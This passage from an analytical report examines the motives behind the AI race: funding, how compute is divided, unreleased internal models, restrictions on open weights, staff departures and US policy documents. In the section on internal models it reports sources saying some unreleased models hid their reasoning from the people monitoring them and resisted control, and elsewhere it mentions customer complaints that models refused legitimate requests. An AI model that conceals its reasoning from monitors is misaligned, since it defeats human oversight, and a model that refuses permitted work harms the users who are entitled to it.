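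The Chinese developers have different sources of funding. Alibaba can use its income from online shopping and cloud computing. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Moonshot has relied on private investors, including Alibaba, and on subscriptions and usage fees for its models. Z.ai raised money by selling shares in Hong Kong.

Of the four, Moonshot and Z.ai are the most exposed to losing customers to other hosts. They need customers as much as OpenAI does, and anyone with enough chips can offer the same models. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with it, which looks like an attempt to recover some of the income lost to them. But a fast follower needs a smaller budget, and a company backed by a cloud business or a hedge fund may not need its models to make a profit at all.

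A long period of low margins would therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic before it hurt Google, and might leave frontier research to the lab with the richest parent company. Google would then have less competition and perhaps less reason to hurry. Open developers might slow down too, despite their low costs, because they would have less to copy if the leader spent less on research.

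## What companies do with their computing power and strongest models

An AI developer has to divide its chips between research and serving customers, and decide which models to sell, give away or keep to itself. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of a company's aims than a mission statement, but most have more than one explanation.

### Research or customers

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. Downing estimates that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that less than a third of it went on serving customers (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figures in the table are Epoch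 AI's, based on press reports.

| Developer and period | Research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than two-thirds of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half of $6.8 billion | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of $16.3 billion | About half |

OpenAI used a smaller share of its computing power for research in 2025, but it did not do less research, because its total capacity more than quadrupled that year. Half of its capacity at the end of the year was more than twice its total capacity at the start.

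The two companies' shares are not quite comparable because Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on other companies' cloud services, while OpenAI did not pay for the chips that ran its models on Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts these chips at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Without them, Anthropic's research share would have been about 67%.

A company may spend heavily on research only to increase sales, so a large research budget does not by itself show that it is in a strategic race. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent, and drug companies do research because new drugs sell. Anthropic's research has also paid off commercially. It spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and its revenue in the next nine months was $33.2 billion.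 Even if better models brought in only a quarter of that revenue, the spending would have made sense for a company interested only in sales. But the same experiments could also lead to automated research, which is why Mowshowitz can read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to pursue both sales and automated research.

How a company divides its research compute doesn't settle whether it is preparing to automate research. OpenAI uses much of its research compute for experiments and only a small share for final training runs, but Epoch AI found that the share for final runs was similarly small at MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer. It was about 12%, excluding MiniMax's video models.

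How a company divides its chips between research and customers reveals more about its priorities when chips are scarce. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's sales were nearly seven times the cost of serving its customers. If extra customers had paid at the same rate, Anthropic could have added nearly $7 billion in sales by moving $1 billion of compute from research to serving them. The true figure would be lower, because the keenest customers had presumably bought already. Even so, the forgone sales made research far more expensive for Anthropic than its compute bill suggests. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have moved some of the chips to customers, though it might have kept them on research if it also cared about next year's sales.

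Anthropic rented expensive chips at short notice in the third quarter, which helped cut its revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The company could have avoided some of that cost by doing less research or turning customers away, but it was evidently willing to accept a thinner margin instead.

### Renting chips to a rival

Some developers rent chips to their competitors. Epoch AI compared five American developers at the end of 2025 and estimated that SpaceX's AI business had the least compute, equivalent to about 615,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX has since begun renting out some of its capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. Google, which probably had the most compute after OpenAI, is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

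If Google expected the first company to automate research to leave all the others behind, it would have a strong reason to keep those chips. Google may be hedging, since it owns part of Anthropic and would share in its success. SpaceX could take its chips back with 90 days' notice if the race became close, but three months is a long time if self-improvement is fast. Both companies have accepted money for chips they could have used in their own research, which is better evidence that they care about the commercial prize than the size of any research budget would be.

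### Models that stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though a company that wanted only sales would normally sell its best model. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In results that are public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

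Safety is the explanation with the most direct support. Mills's sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Many employees therefore think the models can't be released safely. Some also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which suggests these employees think executives want to sell the models rather than keep them mainly for research.

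However, a model that is too dangerous to sell may also be dangerous to use internally. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. Delaying training puts both future sales and the research lead at risk, so neither prize easily explains the delay. But better security also makes a model harder to steal, which would help Anthropic keep a lead.

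Anthropic has made heavy use of at least one model that it did not plan to sell. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using Model 2 for coding, agent tasks and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

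The arrival hypothesis predicts this, but internal use can also be commercial. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller one, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* gives the example of Anthropic distilling its Haiku models from Opus. A company can therefore earn money from a model it never sells by using it to improve the models it does sell.

Running costs are another possible reason to hold a model back. Sacra lists prices of $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If an unreleased model needed ten times as much computing per token as Sonnet, Anthropic would have to charge $100 per million output tokens to earn as much from each chip, and most customers might prefer the cheaper model. But a company worried only about cost could release the model at a high price and let customers decide.

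OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits the safety explanation better. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The public slowdown lasted only a few weeks. When OpenAI released Astra in early September, it initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, meanwhile, updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, which is consistent with wanting to keep its customers.

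Investors make it expensive for AI companies to hold back. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering. A delay would be costly for OpenAI because it needs so much outside money, although its disappointing revenue gave it another reason to wait.

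Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products built on them for fields such as science and business. The companies could then capture much of the commercial prize while giving followers less to distil.

### The cryptography findings

Some AI capabilities matter to governments before anyone can buy them. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

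Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

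On 2 December, before the companies spoke publicly, the National Security Agency called for everyone to upgrade faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to understand the warnings.

The discoveries had strategic value even without being sold, but this doesn't mean the companies sought a strategic advantage. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. A company interested only in sales would have reason to run the same tests, because releasing a model that could break its customers' security would be disastrous for business.

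Anthropic's other cryptographic work suggests that it withheld these findings because they were dangerous rather than to hide its models' abilities. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic announced an attack on standards built for the quantum era, but the attack was theoretical and independent cryptographers called it impractical. A company trying to conceal how far ahead it was would probably not have disclosed any of these three attacks.

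The discoveries may not give the two companies an advantage for long. The companies made them separately, so neither had a monopoly, and they warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. An open-weight model that could find the same weaknesses would make that ability available to every government and criminal at once. The lag between closed and open models therefore matters even without competition for customers, because it affects how much time defenders have to upgrade.

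### The retreat from open release

Several developers that built their reputations on open models now give away less. RedMonk quotes Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, on the commercial problem: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Meta has changed the most. It published some early Llama models on the day it announced them, but it published a later one 96 days after announcing it and never published the weights of the largest, Behemoth. It then kept Muse Spark closed. In August it promised to publish the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, but announced a newer version before publishing them.

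Alderson reports in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba has increasingly released models first on its own paid service, and some of them only there. Alibaba later partly reversed this with Qwen 3.8-Max, releasing a 27-billion-parameter version under a standard open-source licence and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version with commercial restrictions.

Moonshot still publishes its weights, but under stricter terms. The licence for Kimi K2.6 required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products. K3's terms require hosts to negotiate a separate agreement once their revenue reaches $20 million a year, a twelfth of the earlier revenue threshold.

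These terms seem meant to protect profit margins. A rival laboratory can still download K3, study it and use it in research, and a licence is unlikely to deter a foreign army. Alibaba's paid service has no competing hosts until the company publishes the weights, but a developer trying to protect a research lead would not publish them. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, which is enough time to attract some customers but too little to hold back a rival for long.

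Most of these companies have little lead to protect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. But these companies do need money. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

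Meta's case is less clear, because advertising pays for its research. It may be protecting a future business, keeping its research from competitors or acting on Zuckerberg's stated worries about safety. RedMonk thinks companies now delay publishing weights mostly for commercial reasons, but it also says some of American developers' reluctance comes from fear of distillation, which they could have whichever of the two prizes they were pursuing.

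Some developers have become more open. DeepSeek has made its licences more permissive, and OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025 after years of releasing only closed models. Even so, Alderson thinks most of the best open developers might stop publishing their models. He compares open models to generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut the prices of old treatments and concentrate on newer ones. Without open models, the leading laboratories could charge more for the models they already have. In jessicata's analysis, the loss of open models would also restore the full reward for upgrading a product that a free model had been about to overtake.

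OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned officials in Washington about the risks of powerful open models, although OpenAI signed the July letter defending open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, say any resulting rules could entrench the largest companies. Like Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation, such rules would help win both the commercial and the strategic prize.

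### Conduct that separates the hypotheses

Large research budgets, new orders for chips and short delays before release are consistent with all three hypotheses. Renting chips to rivals and tightening licences are clearer evidence for the commercial prize, but that evidence comes mainly from Google, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly all their chips and already keep their best models closed.

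The strongest evidence for the arrival hypothesis would be a model that Anthropic or OpenAI used only for its own research even though it was safe and cheap enough to sell. Model 2 is the closest known case, but it was an exploratory version and only a modest improvement. If either company sold such a model just before an open one caught up, that would fit the single-prize hypothesis better. To tell which hypothesis fits, outsiders would need to know when each company began using a model internally and why it did not sell the model sooner. Anthropic is unlikely to volunteer these details, since it has already redacted much of METR's evidence about its research.

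## Hiring, resignations and recognition: prestige and mission as motives

Some of the rewards in the AI race are personal. A researcher may want to work with the best colleagues, be known for achieving something first, or steer a technology that seems certain to arrive anyway. These motives affect the race because frontier developers depend on people who can easily find work elsewhere. Free models threaten personal rewards less directly than they threaten sales, because downloading a model doesn't transfer its developers' reputation, but they can change how people pursue those rewards.

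### Bidding for researchers

In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta tried to catch up by offering researchers at rival companies large sums to join a new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg approached researchers personally. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new laboratory's chief scientist.

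The best-known refusal came from Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him as much as $1.5 billion over six years, which Meta called inaccurate. Tulloch turned down the offer, then joined Meta in October. Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had refused Meta and that he would not raise individual salaries to match its offers. Altman and Amodei both wanted their remaining staff to feel good about staying, so their accounts are not neutral.

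People who refused Meta's offers did not necessarily put mission before money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, stock worth $4 million at the first valuation was worth nearly $100 million at the second. Anyone who expected even part of that growth had a financial reason to turn Meta down.

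A lead can attract staff because people at the leading laboratory use its best model before anyone can buy it, learn from the colleagues who built it, and own shares that rise with its success. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025, before Meta's campaign, that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

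New staff then help to extend the lead. Suppose two laboratories start with 1,000 equally good researchers each, and every year 80 move from the second to the first while 10 go the other way. After three years the first has 1,210 researchers, 53% more than the second's 790. If both laboratories have the same chips, and chips and labour matter equally, as in Cotra's simple formula, the first does research about 24% faster than the second.

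But hiring can shorten a lead as well as lengthen it, because a follower that hires from the leader can learn how the leader trains its models, which open weights don't reveal. Meta's new team released Muse Spark in April 2026, but the hiring was not enough for Meta to overtake OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Cheap open models affect the competition for researchers mainly by lowering the value of laboratories' shares. If they halved a laboratory's expected value, a $10 million grant of its stock would be worth $5 million, and Google or Meta could outbid it with shares backed by advertising revenue. Open models also let researchers at a university or charity do serious work on near-frontier models, though not on the strongest unreleased ones, which may be what the most ambitious researchers want.

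*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees will become millionaires when they sell their vested stock, but that many cannot sell or give away most of it until next spring. Once they can, anyone who was working mainly to become rich will have less reason to stay. If few people leave, that will be better evidence of motives other than money than today's retention figures are, although unvested stock could still keep some of them at the company.

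### Recognition for giving a model away

In July 2024, before DeepSeek was well known abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves why the company publishes its models. He argued that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects it only for a while, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek would lose little by publishing because its lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He also said engineers find it satisfying when others build on their work, and he expected openness to earn DeepSeek respect and make people want to work there.

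In an earlier interview with Waves, in 2023, Liang gave curiosity about general intelligence as a reason for starting the project. He was recruiting at the time of both interviews, and young researchers are more likely to join a company that talks about curiosity and respect than one that talks about market share. But DeepSeek's conduct fits his account. It published detailed papers as well as weights, and *Nature* put its R1 model on the cover in September 2025. Publishing can also make it harder to keep staff, because rivals can use the names on a paper to decide whom to approach. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek-V2, later joined the phone maker Xiaomi to build its models.

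For a developer like this, open release is a way to win the prize. A rival's free model can still draw attention away from the developer's own, even though it cannot undercut a price of zero. When Moonshot published K3, DeepSeek lost no licence fees but had a new reason to publish something better. The comments on jessicata's post describe the same situation with two open developers, Alice and Bob, one of whom speeds up because the other has taken the title of best open model.

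Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, tested part of this idea on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They studied derivatives, which developers make by adapting someone else's base model, rather than original models such as DeepSeek's. They used metadata for more than 2.5 million models, collected on 3 February 2026, to identify the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and the derivatives that appeared within a year of each. After removing likely spam, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models.

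Their measure of recognition was the number of likes a derivative had received. They estimated how it varied with the derivative's age and competition, holding its downloads and those of its base model constant:

log(likes) = constant − 0.0011 × days after the base model − 0.0665 × log(derivatives of the same base that week) + 0.2988 × log(own downloads) + 0.0597 × log(base model's downloads).

They also allowed for differences between the months in which the base models came out. The table converts the estimates into approximate percentages.

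| Difference between two derivatives | Associated difference in likes |
|---|---|
| Released 100 days later | 10% fewer |
| Twice as many competing derivatives that week | 4.5% fewer |
| Twice as many downloads of its own | 23% more |
| Base model with twice as many downloads | 4% more |

When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis for each month's base models, later releases had fewer likes in 11 of the 12 months. Models released in more crowded weeks had fewer likes in 10 months, though the result was statistically significant in only seven.

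The estimated 33% penalty for releasing a year late has a serious weakness, because the researchers had only the total likes as of February 2026. A derivative released alongside a base model from January 2024 had about two years to collect likes, while one released a year later had about one. That difference could account for much of the penalty, unless most likes come in the first few weeks. Downloads are also partly a result of recognition, so holding them constant may hide some of the benefit of being early.

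The study borrows its framework from Hill and Stein's research on structural biology, which found that scientists finish the most promising projects faster and do them less well because rivals are working on the same thing. The Hugging Face data suggest that people releasing free models still compete for something, and that crowding reduces what each of them gets. The data don't show that developers hurried to win likes. They also can't show whether haste makes models worse, because likes don't measure quality.

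Recognition for being first can be even harder to copy. If one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, an open model that found the same proof months later would bring its developer very little credit. Free models can make a discovery easier to repeat without making it less worthwhile to get there first.

### The argument for being at the frontier

Some people work at frontier developers because they are afraid of what the developers are building. Their reasoning, which Anthropic's founders used to justify starting the company, depends on four claims:

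1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. A developer needs models at the frontier to do the most useful safety research and to influence rivals and governments.
3. A safety-minded developer would use that position better than whoever would otherwise have it.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm the developer does by making the race faster.

Cheap open models support the first claim, because they let more organizations build on recent progress. They partly undermine the second, because outsiders can now do safety research on strong models, and a developer's good example doesn't stop people from removing the safeguards on a rival's published weights. But anyone who still accepts the second claim has to work faster as free models improve, because a given model stays at the frontier for less time. Open models can therefore strengthen a mission-based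 motive to race while weakening the profit motive.

The evidence that a careful leader improves its rivals is weak. Other laboratories have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that pressure from regulators could have produced the same result. The essay credits Anthropic with refusing to relax its limits on military use, which led to a contracting dispute and a court case with the US government. That refusal somewhat supports the third claim, since a company with no principles would have taken the contract.

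Anthropic has also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A company might drop such a pledge because it sincerely believes that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse. It might also drop it because it wants to compete, and give the same argument as an honourable reason. A developer can use this argument to justify moving faster the less it trusts its rivals.

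Two developers can reason this way about each other. In RAND's model of a race, developers have less reason to accelerate when second place is more valuable. The model can also describe this distrust when the value of second place represents how good the world would be if the rival won. A developer that expects its rival to use the victory badly will accelerate, while one that trusts its rival may hold back. A free copy of the winner's system also makes second place more valuable in the model, but it would do little to reassure a developer that fears the wrong people will control the system first.

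### Staff who left, and some who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement in full. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a hubristic gamble and thought that slowing down might require a temporary ban on improving models.

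Two of his former colleagues supported parts of his account without resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger acknowledged Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

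Other people left for related reasons. Joe Benton had moved from Anthropic's safety team towards METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. In an essay in The Atlantic, he asked laboratories to adopt the layers of protection against human error found in nuclear power stations and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Earlier in the year, the researcher Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI with an essay comparing its mistakes to Facebook's, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*.

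| Person | Work | What they think drives the company |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | At Anthropic, the belief that only it would act responsibly |
| Marks (still employed) | Safety research at Anthropic | Commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals |
| Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | Competition that makes falling behind too costly |
| Robinson | Safety reports at OpenAI | A culture of sprinting from launch to launch |

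Coxon's account is the most direct support for mission as a motive, because he attributes it to people whose decision he thinks is wrong and whom he had little reason to flatter. Marks also mentions money, and Robinson's complaint would fit almost any technology company in a hurry. The News International adds that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model after finding safety problems in tests, so the company did not always put speed first.

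Self-selection limits what these people's accounts can prove. Researchers who accept the argument for being at the frontier are more likely to join Anthropic, and those who stop accepting it are more likely to leave. Interviews with current staff alone would therefore exaggerate belief in the mission, and interviews with former staff alone would exaggerate disillusionment. Hubinger and Marks are useful witnesses because they said embarrassing things about their employer and kept their jobs, but they too have a reason to think staying is right.

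It is also unclear how much people give up by leaving. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some readers wanted everyone who resigns over conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold. That would help to show what they gave up, but not whether they were right, since a rich person who gave up little may still be telling the truth. Not every departure is a protest, either. OpenAI said it had parted with three safety researchers in the same period because they had mishandled sensitive information, and a former executive complained that it had not explained what kind of information.

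### Bengio's appeal

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, rejected the idea that each American company must win because only it can be trusted. He admitted that he had long played down the dangers because he loved the work, which he called motivated reasoning. He did not blame people for staying at the companies, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work there was failing to slow the race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

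The effect of following his advice depends on who leaves. Laboratories would probably slow down if many pretraining researchers like Coxon resigned together, but if only safety researchers left, they might move just as fast and take less care, which is Benton's dilemma. Bengio's claim about shipping offers one answer, because losing safety researchers would delay a company that needs their work to release a model. A laboratory that keeps its best models for internal research would be under less of that pressure.

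Bengio has his own interest in recruiting, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Just after Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, he wrote that it lacked time and people. He is therefore competing with AI companies for researchers, and he offers them a mission instead of shares.

His confession also shows why sincerity is weak evidence of motive. People who enjoy their research and are paid well for it have an incentive to believe the argument for staying. They may honestly believe they are at Anthropic to make AI safer and still be there because of the money, the colleagues or the chance to be first. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described another reason, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe. People who stay for that reason aren't pursuing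 any prize, and a free model from China would give them no reason to stop.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price in November's share sale, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not fixed the dates, amounts or recipients.

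They were interested in charity before they were rich. Pollard reports that Jared Kaplan remembers sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which causes could do the most good. The pledge also came before the share sale, in a January 2026 essay in which Amodei warned about concentrated wealth. This makes it less likely that they invented the idea for investors, though a generous founder is also good publicity for a company accused of gambling with people's lives.

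Even if the founders keep their promise, they will still be rich. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the remaining 20% was worth about $28 billion at the sale price, or $4 billion each on average. They will also keep their influence. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) found that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help to decide how the controlling vote is cast. The pledge is better evidence that they don't want the money for themselves than that they don't want power, since people who wanted above all to steer AI would make much the same arrangement.

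People who have pledged Anthropic stock to charity have a reason to defend the company's market even if they have no use for more money, because a higher share price increases their gifts. Each $10 rise in the share price adds about $13.5 billion to what the founders have promised, and a free model that cut the price by a tenth would reduce their promised gifts by about $11 billion. Many employees are in a similar position. Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. If pledges total $23 billion and matching shares $53 billion, as estimated, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. At that rate, someone who pledges $1 million of stock sends $4 million to charity, and a rival would struggle to match that with a cash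 offer.

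## How US and Chinese government documents define the prize

A government can pay for AI research out of taxes, so it can want a lead that never earns any money. Its published plans are imperfect evidence of whether it does, because officials, like executives, write for an audience. The White House uses its plans to win over voters and companies, while Beijing uses them to tell provincial officials and state banks what it will reward. This section examines both governments' documents for what counts as winning, whether anyone can finish first, and whether free models help or hurt.

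### Dominance without a finish line

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sets out the Trump administration's aims. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, describe a race for "global dominance" in AI and compare it to the space race. The Moon landing gave the space race a clear finish line, but the officials don't name one for AI. They write that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here presumably means the chips, models and applications a country supplies, plus everyone who builds on them, so its size depends on users as well as on the quality of the best model.

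The administration also wants the best models. It recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and the fuller text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends giving the armed forces priority access to computing power in a national emergency. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough would want both measures. But the administration blames slow adoption, rather than a lack of good models, for holding back AI's benefits.

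On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the administration promises "economic and security benefits", but the wording in the plan itself is "economic and military benefits". The difference may just be an editor's preference, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from single words in these texts.

Four months after the plan, President Trump told the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), he compares the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The work he ordered is broader and slower than the race for a first-place prize that this comparison suggests. The department must combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models for particular sciences, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It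 had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips. Trump does not mention AGI or open-weight models in the order.

The Department of Energy (2025) hopes the mission will double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which means growth of about 7.2% a year. If another country had to wait for free models and so made the same progress four months later, it would be only about 2.3% less productive than the United States at any given time. The United States could meet its target in full, but a lead that small would hardly let it dominate other countries.

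In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee as director of national intelligence that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. She claimed an extraordinary advantage for early developers of quantum computing, which could let them break the encryption that protects government and financial data, but she made no such claim about AI. She worried mostly about how people use AI, such as to design weapons or choose targets, and about keeping humans in control.

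US intelligence agencies' written assessment gives AI a much larger role than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment describes China as "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad. In public, the agencies judge China's progress at least partly by how widely people use its AI, though their classified view may differ.

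### Exports and free riders

Users matter even more in the administration's export plans. It wants to sell allies everything from chips to applications, and warns that failing to do so would be an "unforced error" that sends them to rivals. It also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. These two aims conflict whenever an American developer publishes a model's weights. If a hospital in Nairobi and a laboratory in Shanghai both download the model, the American ecosystem gains two users, but the laboratory is also free-riding on American innovation.

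Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried that China was already benefiting from knowledge Americans had shared. The administration still favoured openness. It argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, but it leaves each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. The plan offers start-ups and academics better access to computing power, which wouldn't replace the revenue a frontier developer would lose by giving away its best model.

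Free Chinese models are gaining users in the United States too. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* attributes this to price, since developers get about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The administration's Action Plan had already called for "leading open models founded on American values", so the administration is evidently more concerned about who makes free models than about the models being free.

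A company that has built its products on one of these models may be slow to replace it. If replacement takes two years, a model that is good value today could stay in use while several generations of better ones come out, and users would be a more lasting prize than a lead in capability. Doctorow found makers of AI gadgets ready to change supplier with a click, but those companies send requests to somebody else's model. Switching is probably harder for a company that has modified an open model and runs it on its own servers.

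Washington's advisers disagree about how much a lead in capability would help. At a congressional hearing described in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch predicted that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". He called compute the most important input, and free model weights do little to provide compute.

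The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sees another route to leadership. Its *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers adopt cheap Chinese models, their use improves the models, and the improved models attract more developers. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, goes further and argues that the global spread of frontier Chinese systems threatens American security however large the American lead is.

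### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended;
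- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

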